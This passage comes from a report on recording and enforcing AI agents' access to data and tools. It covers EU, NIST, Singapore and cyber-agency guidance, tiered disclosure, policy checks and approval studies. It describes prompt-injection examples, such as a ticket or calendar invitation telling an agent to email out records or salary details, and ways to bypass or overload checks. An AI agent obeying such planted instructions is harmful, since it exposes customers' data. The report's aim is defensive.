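| Vendor to company | What the vendor stores, where and for how long | Booking notes outlive the tickets they came from |
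| Vendor to company | Subcontractors, and the tokens the vendor holds | Staff revoke the wrong credential in an emergency |
| Vendor to company | Advance notice of changes | The record goes out of date |
| Company to vendor | The kind of data behind each token | The vendor protects a mailbox token no better than a calendar token |
| Company to vendor | Where and how it expects the vendor to use each token | The vendor can't recognise misuse |
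| Company to vendor | A security contact who reads messages daily | A warning arrives and nobody acts on it |

The last row may look trivial, but OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat unread in an inbox for public tips.

Some access paths appear only when the vendor and the company combine what they know. Let $E_V$ be the set of links the vendor knows about and $E_C$ the set the company knows about. Suppose only the vendor knows that the scheduler sometimes quotes staff messages in its replies, and only the company knows that the agent can email any address. A route from the staff mailbox to an outsider then exists in $E_V \cup E_C$ but in neither set alone, so each side could review its own links carefully and find nothing wrong.

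The company should join the two sets itself, because a vendor with thousands of customers won't study each one's configuration, and the company has no reason to give a vendor its full map.

### Agents embedded in other products

The exchange can fail completely when a vendor adds an agent to a product the company already uses. For example, the vendor of the ticket system might add an agent that summarises tickets, using the access the product already has. The company hasn't bought an agent or issued a credential, so its record still lists the ticket system as an ordinary data source.

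The company then can't see the new agent's instructions or tools. If the agent uses the product's existing account, the logs won't show which actions were the agent's and which came from the product's other functions. The vendor may also have built the agent with a model and tools from another firm that the company has no contract with.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise owners to use only components they fully understand, including any outside effects and processes those components may trigger. A customer can't follow that advice for an embedded agent without the vendor's help. The company should ask each vendor whether its product contains an agent, what access the agent has, and whether customers can switch it off and still use the product. Until the vendor answers, the company should draw the access graph as if the agent can use everything the product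 can.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but its main documentation duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act has no separate category for agents and classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or serving as a safety component in certain regulated products.

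This test depends little on how much an agent can reach. The support agent can read 50,000 records and email anyone, but it probably wouldn't be high-risk, because its purpose is to answer tickets and book appointments. A recruiter's system that scores CVs probably would be, even if it had no tools. Article 6 exempts some systems with a listed purpose, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

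The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer. A company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. Three sets of duties matter most for a high-risk agent:

| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date |
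| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor its operation |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs for at least six months |

Annex IV requires some of the information that belongs in an access graph. The provider must describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems, and how its own software components feed into one another. It must also describe human oversight and cybersecurity measures. But Annex IV doesn't explicitly mention the scope of a credential or the combined effect of several tools, so a provider could submit something close to the six-box diagram and argue that it describes the architecture.

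Article 12 has a similar gap, because it defines the events to log by their purpose and doesn't explicitly require logging every tool call. Article 26 covers only the logs that the deployer controls. If the support agent were high-risk, the company would have to keep its harness logs for six months instead of 90 days, but the vendor could still withhold its log of mailbox reads.

Article 25 partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The company could use that agreement to obtain the mailbox log. However, the rule exempts suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, and this exemption would cover many MCP servers.

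Authority drift can also shift these duties from one company to another. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a business that buys a support agent and adds one line to its prompt telling it to decide which customers qualify for credit could become responsible for the technical documentation.

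None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

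A company that runs a support agent in the EU already has other duties under the General Data Protection Regulation. If it regularly handles personal data, it must record why it uses the data, what categories of recipient receive it and, where possible, when it will delete it. A vendor that processes the data on the company's behalf needs written authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor to process it. The scheduler's entry lists the vendor's subcontractors as unknown, so the company may have a legal problem as well as a security one. Even a complete data protection record could omit the service account's scope, because the regulation requires the record to describe data and recipients only by category.

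### The six agencies' recommendations

In their May 2026 guidance, six cyber security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can read every customer's record arguably fails that test, however well the company documents it.

For agents that organisations do deploy, the agencies sort their advice by stage and name the main audience for each stage. Four of the recommendations concern the record:

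| Recommendation | Stage | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a trusted registry of agents, bind each identity to authorised roles, and periodically reconcile the registry with the live agents | Design | Developers |
| Keep a trusted registry of third-party components | Development | Developers and vendors |
| Prohibit unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants | Development | Developers and vendors |
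| Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration | Operation | Vendors and operators |

"Operator" here means roughly the deployer. The first row's main audience is developers, but usually only the deployer can see which agents are running. It would make sense for the developer to build the registry and the deployer to maintain it.

During reconciliation, the company should also look for registered agents that no longer run. Their credentials may still work, so the company should revoke them before deleting the agents' entries.

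A chain of grants records who passed authority to whom, with what scope and until when. For a translation helper, it might show that the support team authorised the agent to handle task 4817, and that the agent then created the helper with no tools and a lifetime of 60 seconds. An investigator could use the chain to trace the helper back to the support team.

A company could follow all four recommendations and still not know that the vendor's token can read the staff mailbox. The agent registry would list the support agent, and the component registry would list the scheduler. The chain of grants would omit the token because it covers authority that agents delegate, and an administrator gave this token to the vendor. The privilege log would show the grant if logging began early enough, but the guidance doesn't explain how to combine these records to trace the route. The agencies recommend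 threat modelling and STPA, which could reveal the route if the analyst had all four records.

### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, but neither has produced finished guidance for agents. One builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, by using control overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system.

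NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases. When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, its only overlay draft was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so searches for the old name may miss newer pages.

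Companies can already use controls CA-3 and CA-9 in the general catalogue, which call for documenting the interfaces and information involved in connections with other systems and between internal components. These controls would cover the connections to the scheduler and the email service. But they treat each connection separately, so a company could document both without noticing that the model can copy text from one to the other.

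The second project concerns agents' identities. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, consists largely of questions, such as what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. The project is still at an early stage. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarises the responses and invites further comments, which will inform a draft project description.

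NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that draws on the public comments, criticises current deployments in which people share their own credentials with agents, use keys that last too long, grant broad access or rely too heavily on human approval. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. This would let the company distinguish an embedded agent's actions from those of the rest of the product.

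They also explain that a static API key doesn't prove who is calling, since anyone who has the key can use it. The harness uses such a key for the scheduler, so the company should record how easily someone else could use the key. Existing standards offer better options, including tokens that work only for callers who can prove they hold a separate key. Agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account are harder to document. Fisher and Galluzzo note that this arrangement makes a central registry of agents difficult to maintain.

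Good identity standards would help a company record who may call each tool and with what permissions, but not where information goes afterwards, because the model doesn't need an access token to copy a customer's address from a record into an email.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written a governance framework specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, announced the first version on 22 January. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update, version 1.5, used feedback from more than 60 companies and expanded the advice on multi-agent risks, human accountability and technical controls.

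Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update includes case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents. The third-party case studies are useful for deployers because an agent bought from a vendor is usually harder to document than one built in-house.

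Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that left the vendor's mailbox token out of its record would not break any rule in the framework, though it might still be liable for the resulting harm.

Under the framework, users should also be told what range of actions an agent can take and what data it can access, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A short notice could meet that standard without describing any route between tools.

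### The conflict over disclosure

A full access map is useful to people outside the team that runs the agent. Auditors need it to check that the company has considered combinations of tools. Customers may want to know which vendors can read their data, and incident responders need to find every system that a stolen token can reach. Sophos might have had to make fewer enquiries during the Drift thefts if it had had a current list of its suppliers' connections.

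The same documentation would also help an intruder. The scheduler's entry alone would reveal a token with no expiry date and a gap in the company's logs, which an attacker might otherwise need weeks to discover.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system, as long as the key remains secret. By the same reasoning, the company should restrict the vendor's token, because hiding the entry doesn't make the token safer. An attacker may also learn part of the map without seeing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers who intercept messages between agents could learn how the system works.

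That is a good reason to fix weaknesses, but not to publish them before the company has fixed them. Repairs take time, and some depend on a vendor. A reasonable rule is to publish what an outsider could easily discover by using the service, and to restrict details that an outsider could otherwise learn only with inside access. For example, anyone who receives a reply within seconds can guess that no person checked it, so publishing that fact reveals little.

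### Three tiers of access

The AI Act already divides access in roughly this way for high-risk systems. Authorities can obtain the technical documentation and must protect its confidentiality. Deployers receive instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs, but Article 11 gives them no right to see the full technical documentation. The public can read an entry in an EU database for many systems.

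A company could use three similar tiers for the support agent:

| Tier | Readers | Contents | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The agent reads tickets, looks up customer records, sends emails without a person checking them, and shares booking details with an outside vendor | Credentials, detailed scopes and internal systems |
| Customer record | Business customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Types of data, vendors and subcontractors, storage times, routes out of the company, approval rules and an incident contact | Credential names, network addresses and unfixed weaknesses |
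| Full internal map | Security staff, incident responders and auditors | Every node and edge, with scopes, restrictions and unknowns | Passwords, keys and tokens |

The public summary would describe what the agent does but wouldn't help a customer much after a breach. The customer record would let a business check whether a compromised vendor had access to its data, but once hundreds of businesses have a copy, one of them will probably leak it. The company should therefore leave anything that would cause serious harm if made public out of the customer record, and rely on the confidentiality agreement only as extra protection.

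A summary should hide the details of a route without hiding that the route exists. Suppose the full map contains this chain:

customer records → customer lookup → agent → scheduler → vendor's servers

If the company deleted the three nodes in the middle, the summary would show customer records and the vendor's servers with no link between them. The company should draw an edge from $x$ to $y$ in the summary whenever $x \leadsto y$ in the full map. A business customer would then learn that its details could reach the vendor, but not which account or key the route uses.

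The reader of such a summary still has to trust the company. An auditor could compare the summary with the full map and confirm that no route is missing, and customers could then rely on the auditor's statement without seeing the map. The six agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures, which could include this check. Auditors can usually read the map on the company's own system, so they don't need to take a copy.

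### Protecting the map

People sometimes paste credentials into documents like this map by mistake. NIST notes that keys and tokens often end up unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. The company should scan each version of the map for credentials before anyone shares it.

The agent shouldn't be able to read its own map either. If the company stored the map where the support agent could search it, a stranger could submit a ticket asking the agent to email a copy. The same risk would arise if staff saved the map on the shared drive that the scheduler's vendor asked to read.

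Most employees need only part of the map. The scheduler's owner needs the scheduler's entry and the links around it, whereas an incident responder may need everything within minutes. The company could keep the list of unfixed weaknesses separately, let fewer people read it, and log each time someone opens the full map. It should also generate all three tiers from the same approved record, so that the public summary doesn't describe an agent that has since changed.

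Responders also need a copy of the map outside the company's usual login system, because an attacker who controlled that system could lock them out or alter the map. A signed, read-only copy on separate storage would avoid this. An intruder could steal it too, though, so the company shouldn't keep more copies than it can protect.

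## Does documenting a permission help if nothing enforces it?

The company may document that the support agent's customer lookup needs only the ticket author's details, but the service account will still return any of the 50,000 records. One view is that companies should focus on narrow credentials and automatic checks, because a document can't stop anything. The opposing view is that nobody can write a good check without first finding out what the agent can reach.

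### The case for enforcement first

An accurate list of tokens would not have stopped the Drift thefts. A restriction on network addresses protected Okta, and it would have worked equally well undocumented.

A narrow credential also limits access when the documentation is out of date. If the service account could read only the record of the ticket's verified author, a mistake in the documentation wouldn't expose anyone else's record.

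An unenforced record may even do harm. An article in The Hacker News argues that an inventory of agents with no link to enforcement becomes a static list that gives a company false confidence. The article contains no data and promotes Token Security, which sells enforcement software, but the risk is plausible. A manager who reads that the scheduler's purpose is "bookings" may assume that something prevents other uses.

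*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, criticises three common substitutes for checking each call. Some systems ask for broad approval before work begins, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make. Others hide some tools but don't restrict what the rest can do. Others only log calls, which can't reverse an action such as sending an email. The review also argues that instructions to the model don't count as enforcement. If the company copied its record into the system prompt, the limits in it would still be requests that the model might not follow.

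### What enforcement needs from the record

The same article in The Hacker News calls inventories the foundation for enforcement. One of its example rules lets a support agent read ticket history but not export customer data in bulk. To enforce that rule, the company has to know every way data can leave. If an engineer considers only email, data could still leave through the scheduler's booking notes.

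Software can write some of the rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes AgentBound, a system that derives policies for MCP servers from their source code. Somebody still has to compare each tool's behaviour with its purpose, because the code may do things the company doesn't want. For example, a policy based on the code of the "local" PDF converter that uploaded files might permit the upload.

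Rules that are each correct can also permit a theft when combined, because the agent needs to both read records and send email. A check can catch this if it takes earlier calls into account, and the review describes prototypes that do so. But it found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires. Of the review's seven requirements, this was the only one that all ten families of mechanism covered only partly or not at all. According to the review, this requirement is less urgent for a single agent with fixed tools. It seems more urgent than that for the support agent, which could release many customers' records, one ticket at a time, without breaking a rule on any call.

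Some access never passes through the company's checks. The scheduler's vendor uses the mailbox token on its own servers, so the company can only ask for a narrower token or revoke the existing one, and it can do neither unless it knows the token exists. The same is true of "shadow agents", which employees set up without registering them. The service such an agent calls may receive only a shared key, which doesn't identify the agent or its owner.

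The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do first. A company that knows a credential is too broad should narrow it without waiting for a complete record. If it doesn't know what a credential can reach, it has to find out before it can set a sensible limit. For the support agent, that means restricting the service account now and, at the same time, asking the vendor what the scheduler's token can reach.

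### Generating the policy from the record

A company can join the two by using a program to turn the approved record into a policy, which is a set of rules that software can apply. A decision point outside the model then compares each call with the policy before the call reaches the tool. For the support agent, the policy might include these rules:

| Entry in the record | Rule in the policy | If a call breaks the rule |
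|---|---|---|
| The lookup serves the ticket's author | Return only the verified author's record | Refuse the call |
| The email sender accepts any address | Allow only addresses in the author's record | Hold the email for a staff member |
| The scheduler accepts free-text notes | Allow a name, a date and a time, but no notes | Refuse the call and ask for a booking without notes |
| The scheduler has one approved web address | Connect only to that address | Suspend the scheduler and alert its owner |

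The first two rules would stop a stranger from getting another customer's record by email, even if the model followed the stranger's instructions. They would fail if the ticket system verified the wrong person, or if the agent still had another customer's details in memory.

In the earlier comparison, only 11 of the 19 granted permissions were also declared. If every call goes through the decision point, the policy limits the agent to those 11, even before anyone changes a credential. An attacker who stole a credential and bypassed the decision point would still have everything it grants, so the company should narrow the credentials too.

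The decision point would also refuse the one undocumented use in that comparison, when the ticket reader's account closed tickets. The refusal would prevent harm if a customer's text caused the closures, but if a legitimate new feature caused them, it would break that feature. Errors in the record therefore do more harm once the policy is generated from it, but people also notice some of them sooner. Reviewers still have to look for entries that permit too much, because nobody complains about them.

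OpenAI recommends that operators learn which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and it prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. Suppose a daughter writes on her father's behalf and a limit blocks the lookup of his record. A staff member could confirm that she may act for him and allow one lookup for that ticket. The record of the exception would then show who approved it, why, and when it expired.

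If staff approved 40 such exceptions in a month, the owner might add authorised relatives to the policy. The program shouldn't make that change automatically, because an attacker could then widen the agent's access by repeating the same request.

Anyone who can edit such a record can give the agent more access, so review by a second person becomes more important. The agent should not have permission to edit the record.

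Another approach is to have a language model write a new policy for each task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from a request in ordinary language. The review warns that this is circular, because the model being controlled may help set its own limits, and a manipulated prompt could widen them. Templates that people approve in advance avoid this problem but are less flexible. They should suit a support agent with a few kinds of task better than a general research assistant.

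### Where to check each call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six places for the check:

| Place | What the check can examine | Main weakness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Calls can take another route | Low |
| In the harness | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | It works only within one framework | Low to moderate |
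| In a wrapper around the tool | The arguments, such as an email's recipient | The tool may have hidden side effects | Low |
| At a gateway or tool server | The operation, its target and the token's details | The task may be unknown | Moderate |
| In a sandbox | Files, network connections and programs | It can't judge whether an email suits the task | Moderate |
| At the service that receives the call | The operation and the data it affects | Often only the credential's holder is known | Low to moderate |

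A check close to the data is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it usually has less information about the task.

The review illustrates this with a hypothetical calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, so the system lets it read only that week's calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it will try to look up the salary and then send an email. A check in the harness can refuse both calls without recognising the invitation as an attack, because the calls fall outside the task and come from untrusted text.

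A wrapper around the email tool could block outside recipients, but it couldn't distinguish this message from one the user had requested. The email service would receive only a valid token and an outside address. However, only a check at the service can stop a call that bypasses the harness, so the review recommends using several layers.

The support agent is harder to protect than the calendar assistant because its job is to act on untrusted text. A rule that such text must never lead to an email would block every reply, so the company has to rely more on restricting the recipient and the record, as the generated policy does.

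Checks also take time. A test against fixed rules takes microseconds, but the review estimates that a check that considers the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds a check, a coding agent that made 200 calls would wait 20 seconds. The support agent might make four calls per ticket and wait 0.4 seconds. A system could send only risky calls to the slower check, but an attacker might then overload that check with borderline requests.

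Existing products provide part of this design. The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorisation rules lets a client start with a narrow scope and request more when an operation needs it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role. According to the review, the credential doesn't identify the task in either case. A service could therefore confirm that the support agent may read customer records, but not that ticket 4817 gives it a reason to read a particular record.

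### Asking people to approve each request

Asking the user before each action seems simpler than writing a policy. In a November 2025 study, Wu and colleagues examined how well people make such decisions about their data. They asked 205 US participants, recruited through an online research service, to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about areas such as health, travel and finance. For each item of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always.

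In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. All 20 questions came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might request unnecessary data. Even so, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and nobody made the right choice for every item. When participants correctly judged an item unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time. They also refused some necessary requests, including about 46% of those for Social Security numbers.

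The researchers decided which data each tool needed, and participants had no real data at stake. People might be more careful with their own bank details, or less careful when in a hurry. The study also didn't cover actions such as payments.

Wu and colleagues then built the model that predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It combines a language model, given a user's earlier decisions and personal profile, with predictions based on people who gave similar answers. They tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. At the reported error rates, the model would have wrongly granted access to about 350 of the 2,319 items that users wanted to withhold, and wrongly refused it for about 780 of the 5,244 they wanted to share.

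A program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, since

$$\frac{5{,}244}{7{,}563} \approx 0.69.$$

Without any earlier decisions from the user, the researchers' model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always shares. That program would have made every possible privacy mistake, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge such a model.

When the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would still have to answer about 74% of the requests. The test also left out "share once" and "refuse once", which made up more than half of the answers on average and may be the harder cases.

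A more basic problem is that the model learns what users prefer, and users often share too much, so even a perfect prediction could release data that the task doesn't need. The researchers left enforcement to other systems, which would have to block any request the model refused.

These results suggest that requiring approval for every request would be unreliable as the main defence. For the support agent, it would also take staff time, because customers can't authorise access to other people's records and staff would have to approve the emails. If each draft took 30 seconds to check, 7,000 tickets a week would take about 58 hours.

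*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reserving approvals for actions with serious consequences, including payments, deletions and external messages. Every reply to a customer is an external message, so the company would need a narrower rule, such as holding an email for approval only if it is going to an address that isn't in the ticket author's record. The reviewer should be able to edit or refuse the message, and to see its recipient, its data and the ticket behind it, because an "Allow?" button alone gives them little to judge.

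### Cost and effect on incidents

It is much less clear whether documentation reduces incidents. Neither the tests of AgentRiskBOM nor the studies of tool descriptions compare incidents at companies with and without good records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* does not claim to have adoption or incident data for the configurations it assesses, and OpenAI recommends inventories and gateways but reports no results from either.

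The evidence for enforcement is more direct but also limited. Researchers have tested several systems on simulated tasks with planted attacks. These tests can show that a check blocks an attack, but not how many incidents it prevents in use. The review adds that studies almost always leave out false refusals. Unless those are counted, a system that refused every call would get a perfect score.

Incident rates would be hard to interpret because a company that documents its agents carefully probably enforces limits carefully too. A drill could isolate one benefit of the record. The company could send two groups of responders the same alert that somebody had stolen the scheduler vendor's token, give only one group the record, and compare how long each group took to find everything the token reached and revoke the token. This would measure how much the record helps during a response, but not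 its effect on the number of attacks.

CISA's concern about updating SBOMs for cloud software suggests that keeping an agent's record current could be a burden, although this is the agency's judgement, not a measurement. An agent's record probably needs more manual work than an SBOM because software can't infer a tool's purpose or owner.

The review cites a 2026 survey by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance and the identity software company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The review cautions that surveys by vendors and associations may reflect selection bias or commercial interests. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows how common incomplete records are but not how much harm they cause.

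The party that pays for better controls may not be the one that benefits. The scheduler's vendor would have to separate calendar access from mailbox access, while its customers would get most of the added security. According to the review, a similar split slowed the adoption of email authentication.

Developers inside the company may avoid a process that makes their work harder, and OpenAI also warns that restrictive controls can push people towards less governed agents. The review suggests making registration easy and issuing narrow credentials as part of it. A developer who gets a working credential within minutes of registering an agent has less reason to borrow a colleague's key.
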